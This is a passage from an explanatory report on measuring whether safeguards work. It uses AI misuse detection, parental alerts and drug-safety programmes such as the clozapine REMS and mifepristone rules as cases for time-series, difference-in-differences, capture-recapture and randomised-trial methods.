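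OpenAI's newer results don't fill this gap. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that further changes had improved safe responses by 16% to 52%, depending on the type of case. These results came from internal tests designed to be difficult, so they don't update the rates from real traffic.

In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average. They paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures were working. But many conversations end within five minutes anyway, so the figure is weak evidence without a comparable one for teenagers who saw no reminder.

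Outside testers checked the detection behind another feature, which alerts parents to dangerous conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that they openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and that none of these accounts produced an alert. OpenAI replied that the feature can take hours to activate and that most of the tests had probably ended before then. Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organisation, said that some accounts had been linked long enough for the feature to activate and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced an alert.

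The test is too small to estimate what share of real cases the system misses, but the method is sound because testers who create the cases themselves know how many the system should find. Without such a check, a company that used parental alerts to count teenagers in distress could conclude that teenagers' mental health had improved when alerts had dropped only because the alert system was broken.

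### Separating misuse from detection

A company that regularly examines a random sample of accounts, including those its detector classifies as harmless, can find out why its ban count has risen. Trained reviewers judge every account in the sample against a fixed written definition of misuse. If the company changes its rules, the reviewers apply both the old and the new definition for a while.

Suppose a company with ten million accounts sees its bans rise from 20,000 to 60,000 a month. Each month, reviewers examine 20,000 random accounts.

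| | Earlier month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled accounts that break the old rules | 200 (1%) | 200 (1%) |
| Sampled accounts that break the rules then in force | 200 (1%) | 300 (1.5%) |
| Estimated rule-breaking accounts overall | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Accounts banned | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Share of rule-breakers caught | 20% | 40% |

Bans have tripled because the rules now cover 1.5 times as many accounts and the detector catches twice the share of them (1.5 × 2 = 3). Misuse under the old rules hasn't changed. Based on the ban count alone, the company might have reported a surge in misuse or a major success in enforcement. The example assumes every ban is correct, so a real company would also have to check a sample of bans for mistakes.

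The company should also keep a sample of old data and run each new version of its detector on it. If the new version flags more accounts in that sample than the previous version did, the extra flags can't be due to a change in users' behaviour. This requires storing some data for longer than usual, which reduces users' privacy.

Random samples work badly for rare misuse. If one account in 100,000 belongs to someone planning a serious attack, a sample of 20,000 will usually contain none. Reviewers can check a larger share of the accounts that look suspicious than of the rest, then weight the results to represent all accounts. But if they check only 10,000 of the ten million ordinary-looking accounts, each case they find there counts as 1,000, so finding just one can change the estimate greatly.

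Capture-recapture is another way to estimate what the detector misses. Biologists use it to count fish by marking some, releasing them, and checking how many in a second catch have marks. To use it, an AI company needs two separate ways of finding misuse. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two candidates, the company's own detection systems and reports from users.

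Estimated total = (found by detector × found by reports) / found by both

Suppose the detector finds 600 fraudulent accounts and users report 200, with 60 on both lists. The detector has caught 60 of the 200 reported accounts, or 30%. If it catches the same share of all fraudulent accounts, there are 2,000 in total (600 × 200 / 60). The next month, the detector finds 900, users again report 200, and 90 are on both lists. The estimated total is still 2,000, so the detector found 50% more fraudulent accounts because its detection rate rose from 30% to 45%.

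This works only if being on one list does not change an account's chance of being on the other. In practice the lists often influence each other. In *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), OpenAI says it began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp. If such leads increased the overlap in the first month from 60 to 120, the estimate would fall from 2,000 to 1,000 with no change in the actual amount of fraud. A company can reduce this error by recording whether its detector had flagged an account before the outside report arrived.

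If users report crude scams while the detector finds mostly technical attacks, the two lists overlap very little and the capture-recapture estimate is too high. The estimate is too low if some fraudsters fool both users and the detector. The company also has to match people or networks instead of accounts, because one reseller with 20,000 accounts could otherwise dominate the result. Because of these problems, capture-recapture is most useful as a check on the audit sample. If the two methods give very different totals, at least one of them is missing a large group of misusers or counting innocent people as misusers.

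## Comparing outcomes before and after a control is added or removed

An accurate count of harm shows a safeguard's effect only if the evaluator can also estimate how much harm would have occurred if the safeguard had not been added or removed. When the safeguard starts or stops on a known date, the easiest estimate is the amount of harm just before that date. This estimate is good only if nothing else was changing at the time.

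### Why a simple before-and-after comparison misleads

Suppose a drug injures 100 people in the first month of a study and two fewer each month after that, because doctors are gradually learning to use it more safely. After a year the regulator makes a blood test compulsory, but the test has no effect. Injuries average 89 a month in the first year and 65 in the second. The regulator could truthfully report that injuries fell by 27% after the test became compulsory, although the whole fall came from the doctors' learning.

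The FDA noticed this problem with the training programme for long-acting opioids. A rising trend can also hide a benefit, as in the earlier example of identity checks and fraud.

The timing of a control can also mislead, because regulators tend to act after bad news. Some bad months are due to chance, and a more ordinary month usually follows them whatever the regulator did.

### The interrupted time series equation

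An interrupted time series deals with an existing trend by measuring it. The evaluator records the outcome at regular intervals, fits one straight line to the period before the change and another to the period after it, and compares the later line with the continuation of the earlier one. The usual equation is:

outcome = b0 + b1 × time + b2 × after + b3 × time since change

"Time" counts the months from the start of the study. "After" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. "Time since change" is 0 until the change and then counts the months since. A statistics program finds the four b values that best fit the data.

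Now let the blood test in the example work. The regulator introduces it in month 12, and the program finds these values:

| Coefficient | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b0 | Level at the start | 100 injuries a month |
| b1 | Monthly trend before the change | −2 |
| b2 | Immediate jump or drop at the change | −6 |
| b3 | Difference between the new monthly trend and the old one | −1 |

At month 12, the test immediately cuts monthly injuries to 70, from the 76 there would have been on the old trend (100 − 2 × 12). Injuries then fall by three a month instead of two. By month 18 there are 52 injuries a month, compared with 64 on the old trend, so the test is preventing 12 a month, which is b2 plus six times b3.

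Injuries average 89 a month in the first year and 53.5 in the second. Someone who compared only these averages would conclude that the test prevented 35.5 injuries a month. In the time series analysis, the test accounts for 11.5 of those and the earlier trend accounts for the other 24.

The coefficient b3 is the change in slope, not the slope of the new line, which is b1 + b3. In the Medicare study of fast-acting fentanyl, the drop of about six percentage points when the programme began corresponds to b2. The later decline of roughly half a point a month is b1 + b3, so it can be attributed to the programme only to the extent that it was steeper than the earlier trend.

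Evaluators should decide in advance whether they expect the level or the slope coefficient to change, because accepting either gives them two chances to find an effect by luck. A rule that pharmacies all start enforcing on the same day should produce a jump in the level, while training that doctors take over several years should change the slope.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued. This is reasonable only for a limited time, since the projection in the example reaches zero after 50 months. Neighbouring months also tend to have similar values, so 24 months of data contain less information than 24 independent measurements would. If the analysis doesn't account for this, the margin of error will usually be too small.

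### Adding a comparison group

If newspapers report a drug's dangers in the same week that a test becomes compulsory, the equation credits the test with the effect of both. Evaluators can try to separate the two by studying people who saw the same news but didn't need the test. This is the idea behind difference-in-differences:

Effect = change where the rule changed − change where it didn't

Suppose one state abolishes a rule requiring a blood test and a neighbouring state keeps it. The share of patients tested falls from 80% to 70% in the first state and from 78% to 74% in its neighbour, perhaps because laboratories there are short of staff. The estimated effect of abolishing the rule is the difference between the two changes, −10 − (−4), or a fall of six percentage points.

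That estimate is right only if testing would have fallen by four points in both states had both kept the rule. Statisticians call this the parallel-trends assumption. It allows the two states to start at different levels. The evaluator can't check it directly, because one state did abolish the rule, but can check whether testing changed by similar amounts in both states in earlier years. If testing was already falling three points a year faster in the state that abolished the rule, half of the six-point effect probably reflects that earlier trend.

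The estimated effect can depend on whether changes are measured in absolute numbers or percentages. If injuries fall from 40 to 20 per 1,000 patients in one state and from 10 to 5 in another, subtracting the second fall from the first gives an effect of 15 per 1,000, although injuries halved in both. An evaluator should compare percentage changes unless there is reason to expect that both states would have had the same absolute change had the control not changed.

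Often no single comparison group fits well. A synthetic control is a weighted average of several unaffected groups. Researchers choose the weights so that the average follows the affected group as closely as possible before the change. The figures in this invented example are injuries per million people.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country that adds a control | 50 | 46 | 42 | 33 |
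| Country A, no control | 40 | 38 | 36 | 34 |
| Country B, no control | 60 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| Half of A plus half of B | 50 | 46 | 42 | 38 |

The mixture matches the affected country for three years and then predicts 38 injuries per million, so the control appears to have prevented five per million. A difference-in-differences comparison of years 3 and 4 would have given an estimate of seven using country A alone, or three using country B alone.

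To judge whether a gap of five could be chance, the evaluator repeats the calculation for each unaffected country as if the change had happened there. If several show a gap as large, the result is weak evidence of an effect. If the affected country has the largest gap among 21 countries, the probability of that happening by chance is about 5%.

The match should cover much more than three years before the change, because a mixture of enough countries can fit a short series by coincidence. No mixture can match a country whose injury rate is higher than every other country's. American drug programmes usually apply to the whole country at once, so their evaluators would have to find comparison groups abroad, where health care works differently.

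### Clozapine and a programme that never fully worked

Clozapine is the only drug approved in the United States for schizophrenia that other drugs have failed to control. It can cause severe neutropenia (called agranulocytosis in older studies), a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight bacteria, and patients can die of the resulting infections. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that within six months of the drug's introduction in Finland in 1975, 17 patients had developed agranulocytosis and eight had died.

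The FDA therefore approved clozapine in 1989 on condition that patients had weekly blood tests and that pharmacies dispensed it only to those who did. By 2008 manufacturers were running six separate programmes, and in 2015 the FDA merged them into a single REMS. Doctors were to test patients every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six and monthly after that. They had to send the results to a central system, which would authorise the pharmacy to dispense the drug.

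The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), a briefing for outside advisers, acknowledges that the programme had not worked as intended for nine years. The website failed and callers waited a long time for help. In August 2016 the manufacturers estimated that 52% of patients would be refused clozapine if the system required a current test result. Many of these patients may have had the test without anyone recording it, and stopping clozapine suddenly can bring on psychosis, so the FDA didn't enforce the requirement.

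The FDA began enforcing the certification of doctors and pharmacies in February 2019. It stopped in November 2021, when a new contractor's system again left patients without their medicine. By late 2024 the agency was enforcing none of the main requirements, although about 65% of outpatients were still taking part.

This history makes it hard to evaluate the programme by comparing outcomes before and after its launch. An interrupted time series needs a date on which something changed, and the official dates for clozapine don't reliably match changes in clinics.

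The programme's own data were also unreliable. Between January and mid-November 2021, it recorded severe neutropenia in 176 patients. In the year after it introduced a new form, it recorded 5,467. Many doctors had apparently entered the blood count in thousands, typing 8 where the form required 8,000. An evaluator who put these figures into the equation would have found a very large b2 at the date of the new form, with no change in patients' health.

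### What the FDA's re-evaluation found

The FDA and its partners couldn't answer the question from the programme's records, so they used other data. The table below includes Sentinel, the FDA's network of health care databases.

| Data | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims, with Brigham and Women's Hospital | 62,003 starts of clozapine treatment | 63% followed a blood count in the previous month; a median of 2.1 tests a month in the first six months, when about four were due |
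| Insurance claims, with the same hospital | 16,873 people starting clozapine, matched with as many starting olanzapine, another antipsychotic | Over six months, 5.9 hospital stays with neutropenia per 1,000 person-years on clozapine and 2.7 on olanzapine |
| Sentinel claims | About 207,000 treatment episodes, 2010–2023 | In 7% to 10% of episodes, tests were never more than ten days apart in the first six months |
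| Sentinel laboratory results | 2,223 episodes with complete results, out of 164,971 | Six confirmed cases of severe neutropenia, or 8 per 1,000 person-years |
| Veterans Affairs (VA) health records | 6,488 people starting clozapine, 1999–2023 | Severe neutropenia in 0.4% within a year; 48 cases in all, two of them fatal |

Patients seemed to be having far fewer blood tests than the label recommends, but few died. Insurance claims miss some tests, especially those done in hospitals, but probably not enough to explain the whole shortfall. The FDA considered the VA study the most reliable because the VA has nearly complete records of blood counts. It also suspected that VA doctors tested more carefully than others. If so, the low death toll among VA patients doesn't show that patients elsewhere can safely go without tests.

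None of these studies could isolate the programme's contribution, as the FDA admitted. The Sentinel data came closest to a before-and-after comparison. Patients were tested in the month before treatment in 69% of episodes up to September 2015, when the FDA approved the single REMS, 65% from then until the end of 2019, and 63% from 2020. These three averages are not enough to tell whether the REMS reduced testing, because the patients also changed. Medicare's share of the episodes dropped from 87% to 52% and then rose to 64%. The last period also included the pandemic, when the FDA let doctors omit tests. Monthly figures for each insurer might have made it possible to separate these influences.

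In November 2024 the FDA put the evidence to 15 voting advisers. According to its *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024), they voted 14 to 1 that safe use did not depend on doctors documenting blood counts and pharmacies verifying them through the REMS. They also voted 14 to 1 that the REMS's compulsory education was unnecessary. Most expected doctors to keep testing without the requirement. Others accepted that some patients would miss tests, because they thought untreated schizophrenia was more dangerous. The adviser who voted to keep the documentation thought it was useful in the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest.

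In February 2025, the FDA told doctors, pharmacies and patients that it no longer expected them to take part in the clozapine REMS, Psychiatric News reported in *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS*. The programme formally ended on 13 June 2025. The FDA (2025) still recommends blood tests at the intervals on the label. Comparing outcomes before and after the change will therefore test the effect of the registration, paperwork and pharmacy checks. It will test the effect of the blood tests only if doctors stop ordering them.

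### Whether the blood tests prevent deaths

The FDA is much more confident about the blood tests than about the REMS. Of 112 cases of severe neutropenia reported worldwide by the end of 1986, before testing was widespread, 35% were fatal. Of the 585 cases by August 1997, with weekly tests in place, about 3% were fatal. The FDA concludes that monitoring has reduced deaths.

This simple before-and-after comparison has the usual weaknesses. Doctors also became better at treating neutropenia, so some of the improvement would have happened without more tests. More tests also find more mild cases, which lowers the fatality rate even if no deaths are prevented. If doctors used to notice 100 cases a year because the patients were seriously ill, and 35 died, the fatality rate was 35%. If routine tests then reveal another 250 patients a year who would have recovered unnoticed, the rate falls to 10%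 even though 35 people still die.

Mild cases are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. To lower the fatality rate from 35% to 3% with no fewer deaths, testing would have to increase the number of recorded cases almost twelvefold. There is some evidence against an increase that large. *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring* (Verdoux, Bittner and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 108 studies and 448,647 clozapine users, in which agranulocytosis was equally common in studies from before and after monitoring began in 1990.

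Verdoux and colleagues, European specialists who want to relax the rules, present this result as part of their case. It is a good reason to doubt that blood tests prevent many cases of agranulocytosis, but it doesn't settle whether they prevent deaths. Testing can save a patient who already has the condition, because the doctor can stop the drug and treat any infection early. If 900 of every 100,000 users develop agranulocytosis in both periods, and the share of them who die falls from 35% to 3%, deaths fall from 315 to 27.

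Testing could also have prevented some cases even if the number recorded stayed the same. For example, doctors might recognise only 600 of 900 cases without tests, whereas with tests they might prevent 300 and recognise the other 600. The studies from before and after 1990 also covered different patients, so their results can't be compared precisely. Frequent testing in the early months probably saves lives, but nobody knows how many.

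### British patients with fewer tests

The risk of agranulocytosis is much lower after the first year on clozapine, so later testing should be considered separately. During the pandemic, some British clinics began testing long-term patients every 12 weeks instead of every four. *The Safety of 12‐Weekly Monitoring of Neutrophil Count in Long‐Term Clozapine Patients* (Taylor, Gee and colleagues, 2025) reports no recorded cases of agranulocytosis among 1,025 of these patients over a total of 3,366 patient-years.

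The absence of cases is reassuring, but less so than it seems, because Taylor and colleagues would have expected only 1.04 to 1.75 cases in a group of this size, based on earlier studies. With so few expected, there is a 17% to 35% chance of seeing none even if the risk is unchanged. The data are also compatible with a higher risk. By a standard rule of thumb, zero cases in 3,366 patient-years rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.9 per 1,000 patient-years, which is roughly two to three times the expected rate.

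The study had no comparison group, and its patients were already at low risk. They had taken clozapine for ten years on average, and clinics were supposed to exclude anyone with a history of neutropenia. Taylor and colleagues argue that a group with monthly tests would have added little, since there were no cases to compare. But because so few cases were expected, a much larger study of both schedules would have been better.

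Taylor and colleagues' most persuasive argument is that in clozapine-induced agranulocytosis, the blood count typically falls from normal to almost zero over about two weeks, so even monthly tests may miss the fall. They suggest that monthly and three-monthly tests may be similarly inadequate. This somewhat overstates the similarity, because if the fall takes 14 days, a test every 28 days has a 50% chance of landing within it, and a test every 84 days has a 17% chance. The speed of the fall still supports their proposal to teach long-term patients to seek a blood test as soon as they have a fever, instead of relying on scheduled tests.

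### Clozapine prescribing after the programme ended

Preusch and colleagues published an interrupted time series in October 2026 on what happened after the FDA dropped the clozapine REMS. They used electronic health records from January 2024 to spring 2026 for 201,335 American adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder, and took March 2025 as the date of the change. They measured how many patients started clozapine per 10,000 person-months (one person-month is one patient followed for one month).

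The trend was almost flat before the change (b1 = 0.05). The rate did not jump immediately afterwards (b2 = −0.52, with a margin of error from −3.87 to 2.83), but it then climbed by about 0.76 a month, from 12.14 in March 2025 to 26.45 in April 2026. Preusch and colleagues also tried June 2025 as the date of the change and again found a rising slope without a jump.

A gradual rise is plausible, because doctors who had avoided clozapine for years would need time to change their habits. A large jump would have been surprising, since the FDA had stopped enforcing the programme's main requirements in 2021.

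The rate has a serious problem, however. It rose although fewer patients were starting the drug.

| Monthly average | Before March 2025 | From March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients starting clozapine | 154 | 140 |
| Patients who could have started it | 157,320 | 102,989 |
| Starts per 10,000 person-months | 9.86 | 14.99 |

The denominator, the number of patients in the database, shrank by about a third, with much of the decline after late 2025. If the missing patients were a random sample, the number of starts should have fallen in the same proportion, and the rate is still informative. But the missing patients may have been people who seldom saw a psychiatrist. For example, if a database has 150,000 patients and 150 of them start clozapine each month, the rate is 10 per 10,000. If 50,000 patients who rarely attend a clinic and never start clozapine then drop out of the database, the rate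 rises to 15 per 10,000, even though doctors are prescribing as before.

Preusch and colleagues warn that the shrinking denominator may have affected the rate and that they had no comparison series. They could strengthen the study by counting starts only at hospitals that supplied data throughout, and by following another antipsychotic in the same records. If starts of that drug rose just as steeply per 10,000 patients, the end of the REMS would not explain the increase they found. European countries would make a poor comparison group because, they report, European rules now also allow some long-term patients to have fewer tests.

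The study measured access to clozapine but did not count cases of neutropenia. A full evaluation would need to weigh access against harm. Even a real increase in prescribing wouldn't show whether the drug had become more or less dangerous for each person who takes it.

### Mifepristone in Ontario

The removal of restrictions on mifepristone in Canada provides a much larger test. Mifepristone, taken with a second drug, misoprostol, ends an early pregnancy. It went on sale in Canada in January 2017 under restrictions like those in the United States, including special training for prescribers and a rule that patients take the drug under observation. Regulators removed these restrictions step by step until 7 November 2017, according to *Trends in Abortion Rates in Ontario, Canada*. From then on, any doctor or nurse practitioner could prescribe the drug and any pharmacist could dispense it.

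*Prescribing abortion pill without restrictions safe and effective*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, describes a study of 314,859 abortions in Ontario between January 2012 and March 2020. The researchers fitted a trend to the five years before mifepristone was available and compared it with outcomes after the restrictions ended. They excluded the ten months in between from the time series because the rules were changing quickly.

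| Outcome | Before mifepristone | Without restrictions | Difference from the projected trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortions a year per 1,000 women aged 15–49 | 11.9 | 11.3 | 1.2 higher |
| Share of abortions by medication | 2.2% | 31.4% | 28.8 points higher |
| Complications | 0.74% | 0.69% | 0.06 points higher (−0.07 to 0.18) |
| Severe adverse events, such as sepsis or a transfusion | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.01 points higher (−0.06 to 0.03) |
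| Ectopic pregnancy found afterwards | 0.15% | 0.22% | 0.03 points lower (−0.19 to 0.09) |
| Pregnancy that continued to delivery | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.08 points higher (0.04 to 0.10) |

Several of these outcomes change direction once the researchers allow for the earlier trend. The abortion rate fell, but by less than the trend predicted. Complications also fell slightly but ended slightly above the projection. The margin of error for that difference includes zero, so there is no clear evidence of a change. More pregnancies continued to delivery, probably because medication fails a little more often than surgery.

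Almost a third of abortions moved to a drug that any pharmacist could dispense, and the overall rate of complications hardly changed. This is good evidence that unrestricted access did not cause a large increase in harm. The LSHTM summary includes the stronger claim that "restrictions on the abortion pill are not necessary for safety". The study supports that conclusion less directly, for three reasons.

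The main limitation is that the researchers compared a period without mifepristone to a period with unrestricted mifepristone, so they measured the combined effect of introducing the drug and leaving it unrestricted. To isolate the effect of the restrictions, they needed to compare restricted with unrestricted use. The restricted period lasted only ten months, and medication accounted for 8% of abortions in it. Complications followed 0.67% of all abortions in those months and 0.69% afterwards. The similar rates are encouraging, but the period was too short and its rules changed too much to reveal much about the effect of the restrictions.

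Severe events were also very rare, with 29 in the unrestricted period. The margin of error runs from 0.4 to 3.4 times the projected rate, so the study can't rule out a tripling. But even if the risk tripled, it would still be about one in 1,000, and that absolute risk matters more for policy than the ratio does.

The last reason is that Ontario's public insurance covers abortion and the treatment of complications, so patients with symptoms can see a doctor without worrying about the bill. The same drug under the same rules could do more harm in the United States if patients there delay seeking help because of the cost.

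### The dispute over mifepristone in the United States

In 2023 the FDA lifted its requirement for an in-person visit to obtain mifepristone. Certified prescribers can now prescribe it by video or telephone, and certified pharmacies can mail it. In September 2025 the FDA announced that it would re-examine that decision. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the agency cited a "lack of adequate consideration" in its earlier approvals and pointed to recent studies that raised safety concerns.

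Louisiana sued the FDA in October 2025. On 1 May 2026 a federal appeals court temporarily restored the in-person rule, according to ArentFox Schiff's *US Supreme Court Restores Access to Mifepristone*. Two weeks later the Supreme Court blocked that order, leaving the 2023 rules in place while the case continued, according to KFF's *Supreme Court Leaves Mifepristone Access Unchanged* (2026). The FDA's review was still under way at the time.

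Even perfect evidence that the drug is equally safe when mailed would settle only part of this dispute. Louisiana bans abortion, and KFF's *Louisiana v. FDA* explains that the state also objects to the 2023 rules because they interfere with its power to regulate abortion within its borders.

An interrupted time series cannot easily isolate the 2023 change's effect on safety, even though the change had a clear date and affected the whole country. Only months earlier, in June 2022, the Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion, and many states then banned it. The ruling and the bans changed who had abortions, where and how early. Women in those states may also be less willing to tell a doctor how a complication began, so recorded complications could fall even if safety did not improve.

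Drug Topics (2026), a trade magazine for pharmacists, reports that pharmacies filled an average of 17.9 prescriptions for mifepristone a month before the change, and that the number then rose to more than 2,730. This increase measures access, not harm, and it exaggerates the gain in access because some of these patients would previously have got the drug from a clinic.

### What removing a safeguard can show

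When a programme has been in force since the drug's approval, there is no period without it until it is removed. By then, researchers usually have years of data on how patients fared with it, which makes the trend before removal easier to estimate.

A removal study is also more useful than a launch study to a regulator deciding whether to keep a programme, because it estimates what the programme still adds rather than what it added when it was new. These estimates can differ greatly. If a programme raises the share of patients tested from 20% to 90%, and doctors then learn to test out of habit, removing it years later might lower the share only to 85%. It would be wrong to keep the programme because of the initial 70-point gain, or to conclude from the five-point drop that it had never done much.

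Habits can fade slowly, however. New doctors may never acquire them, and hospitals may drop reminders that no rule requires. An evaluator who looks only for an immediate jump could conclude that the removal was harmless even when b3 already suggests a worsening trend. The follow-up has to last long enough to detect a change in slope.

Removing a safeguard can cut off the data needed to evaluate the removal. The clozapine registry depended on doctors submitting blood counts, and the FDA recognised that without this requirement the programme would collect no test results. Evaluators should therefore arrange another source of data before the safeguard ends, such as hospital records that already contain several years of results. Removal may also show how many patients the programme's burden had kept from treatment, which a count of injuries leaves out.

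### When removal is too dangerous to try

Before removing a safeguard, a regulator should estimate how much harm would occur before anyone noticed that removing it was a mistake. In the VA study, about four in every 1,000 new clozapine patients developed severe neutropenia within a year. If removing a control raised this to six, researchers would need about 19,500 new patients in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms. By then, about 39 extra patients would have developed severe neutropenia, and at the VA's fatality rate of 4%, one or two of them would have died.

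A regulator might accept that if the control was keeping many people from a drug that prevents suicides. But in the records that Preusch and colleagues used, about 150 patients a month started clozapine, so it would take more than ten years to reach 19,500. A regulator that relied on those records alone would have no realistic chance of finding out whether removing the control was a mistake.

Removing a control is more dangerous when harm takes longer to discover, because restoring the control would not undo the harm already done. With a drug that causes birth defects, nine months can pass between the harm and its discovery. If ending compulsory pregnancy tests led to ten damaged pregnancies a month, there could be 90 before the first affected baby was born, unless scans revealed the problem sooner.

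Removing a safeguard to measure its effect is hardest to justify when a single failure could kill thousands of people. It would be reckless, for instance, to switch off an AI filter against biological weapons for a year to see what happened. The result could be a catastrophe, and the more likely result, no attack, would be almost no evidence about the filter's effect because such attacks are rare.

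For less extreme risks, a regulator can relax a control in stages, starting with the people at lowest risk. The British clinics did this when they kept frequent tests for new clozapine patients and reduced them only for people who had taken the drug for at least a year. The regulator should also decide in advance how many cases would lead it to restore the control, and make sure it can do so quickly.

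## Randomised trials of safeguards

If a company or regulator introduces or relaxes a control in stages and chooses by lottery who goes first, the rollout is a randomised trial. The people still waiting for the change show what would have happened without it.

### What a lottery adds

Difference-in-differences works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the safeguard. Assigning the safeguard by lottery gives evaluators good reason to believe this, because it tends to balance the groups on every characteristic, including unrecorded ones such as how careful people are. The groups can still differ by chance, but evaluators can calculate how large such differences are likely to be.

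*Effect of Prescriber Notifications of Patient's Fatal Overdose on Opioid Prescribing* (Doctor, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of 809 clinicians in San Diego County who had each prescribed an opioid to a patient who later died of an overdose. The county's medical examiner wrote to 385 of them about the death. The table gives the average weekly dose of opioids per clinician, in milligrams of morphine or the equivalent.

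| | Before | 4 to 12 months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who got the letter | 328 | 132 | −60% |
| Clinicians who got no letter | 329 | 142 | −57% |

The researchers estimated that the letter itself reduced prescribing by 7.1%, with a margin of error from 0.4% to 13.8%. Prescribing fell by 60% among clinicians who got the letter, but it fell almost as much among those who did not. Following only the first group could therefore have made the letter's effect look much larger than it was.

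### Why drug programmes rarely include a trial

The European Medicines Agency notes that risk-minimisation measures usually apply to the whole target population, which may leave no control group. In the United States, a trial that gave some patients a drug without its REMS would also expose them to a risk the FDA had already judged unacceptable.

This objection was weaker for long-acting opioids, since most doctors prescribed them without taking the voluntary training. Pink Sheet's *REMS Assessment Challenges Shine Through In Opioids Review* (2016) reported that the FDA's advisers wanted studies that followed people over time, and possibly a randomised trial. The manufacturers' joint group later said that assessing the programme's impact was essentially impossible. Manzo's *Background on the Opioid Analgesics REMS* set out the FDA's own summary of the advice for a workshop in December 2020.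 That summary lists better surveys and before-and-after comparisons linked to the training, but no trial.

In 2018 the FDA told the manufacturers to compare doctors who had completed the training with doctors who hadn't. According to FDA slides, the manufacturers had earlier proposed a similar study, which would match doctors who had completed one large course with others who had not and compare trends in their prescribing. But doctors who choose to take a safety course may already be more careful than those who don't, and matching them on specialty or past prescribing may not remove that difference.

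At the FDA workshop, the epidemiologist Alec Walker suggested randomising the invitations instead. Evaluators would compare all the doctors they had invited with all those they hadn't, whether or not the invited doctors attended. This measures the effect of offering the course, which is what the programme does. Evaluators can also estimate the effect of attending. If 28% of invited doctors attend and the invited group has 2.8% fewer overdoses than the uninvited group, they would estimate that the course prevented 10% of overdoses among the attenders' patients (2.8 / 28). This assumes that the course didn't affect anyone else's patients, that all the doctors' patients had similar numbers of overdoses to begin with, and that no uninvited doctor took the course.

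Another speaker, Alexander (2020), recommended using existing differences in when and where doctors had trained (*Rethinking Study Designs to Quantify REMS Effectiveness*). This is easier to arrange than a lottery, but the places that train their doctors first may be those with the worst opioid problems or the best-run hospitals.

NCHR, an American health research group, asked the FDA's advisers to support both compulsory training and rigorous tests of whether it reduced the risks (NCHR, 2016). To do both, the FDA would have had to make the training compulsory in some places before others.

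In a short section of its 2021 draft guidance on evaluation methods, the European Medicines Agency said that a randomised trial may suit parts of a regulatory action, particularly safety information and the channels for distributing it, but that few examples existed. The contents list of the 2024 version has no heading for randomised trials. The agency's published list of changes mentions a revised structure but gives no reason for the missing heading.

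The industry doesn't seem to have asked for the removal, at least not in the comments from its European federation, EFPIA. In its *Submission of comments on 'GVP Module XVI Addendum II'* (2021), EFPIA made about 30 comments on the draft, none of them on the trial section. It did ask the agency to say at the start of its advice on control groups that these are generally not possible. The agency may have decided that trials belonged elsewhere, since it also renamed the surrounding section "pharmacoepidemiological methods", a term that usually refers to observational studies.

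### Trials of warnings to doctors

Letters to doctors are among the few drug safety measures that researchers have randomised. *Physician antipsychotic overprescribing letters and cognitive, behavioral, and physical health outcomes* (Harnisch, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied 5,055 primary care doctors who prescribed unusually large amounts of quetiapine to Medicare patients. Half received three letters saying that their prescribing was high and under review, and the other half received a placebo letter. Among patients with dementia, the warnings reduced quetiapine use by 0.7 days per 90 days in nursing homes and by 1.5 days per 90 days elsewhere.

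The researchers also checked whether the warnings had harmed patients, since doctors often prescribe quetiapine to calm people with dementia. They found no sign of more agitation, hospital stays or deaths. The margin of error for agitated behaviour ran from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 0.8, so a large increase is unlikely. This is good evidence that the warnings were safe, but it doesn't show that patients became healthier. A change of about a day in 90 was unlikely to produce a detectable drop in deaths.

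Other letters have been less effective. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a US government unit that tests public programmes, cites an earlier study in which Medicare letters about controlled substances had no detectable effect on prescribers.

*The Additional Value of an E-Mail to Inform Healthcare Professionals* reports a 2013 Dutch trial of adding an e-mail to a warning letter about pegaptanib, an eye drug that can cause a serious rise in pressure inside the eye. All 215 eye doctors and hospital pharmacists in the trial were due to get the letter, and the Dutch regulator also sent 110 of them an e-mail. Two weeks later, 81% of respondents in the e-mail group knew of the danger, compared with 47% of the others. Nine people in the e-mail group said they had acted on the warning, compared with none in the other group.

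These percentages are based on only 21 and 19 people, because fewer than one in five answered the questionnaire. The lottery made the original groups comparable, but not necessarily the people who answered. If the e-mail prompted the most conscientious doctors to respond, some of the difference in knowledge would come from who answered. Measuring results from prescription records or usage logs avoids this problem.

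### Trials that leave nobody with less protection

Everyone in the Dutch trial got the standard warning. AI companies could use several designs with the same advantage.

A company that can't introduce a safeguard everywhere at once can choose the order at random. This design is called a stepped-wedge trial. In the invented example below, fraud is rising in three regions, and a new identity check prevents a quarter of the fraud. The figures are frauds per million users, and an asterisk marks where the check is in force.

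| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 40 | 33* | 36* | 39* |
| Region B | 40 | 44 | 36* | 39* |
| Region C | 40 | 44 | 48 | 39* |

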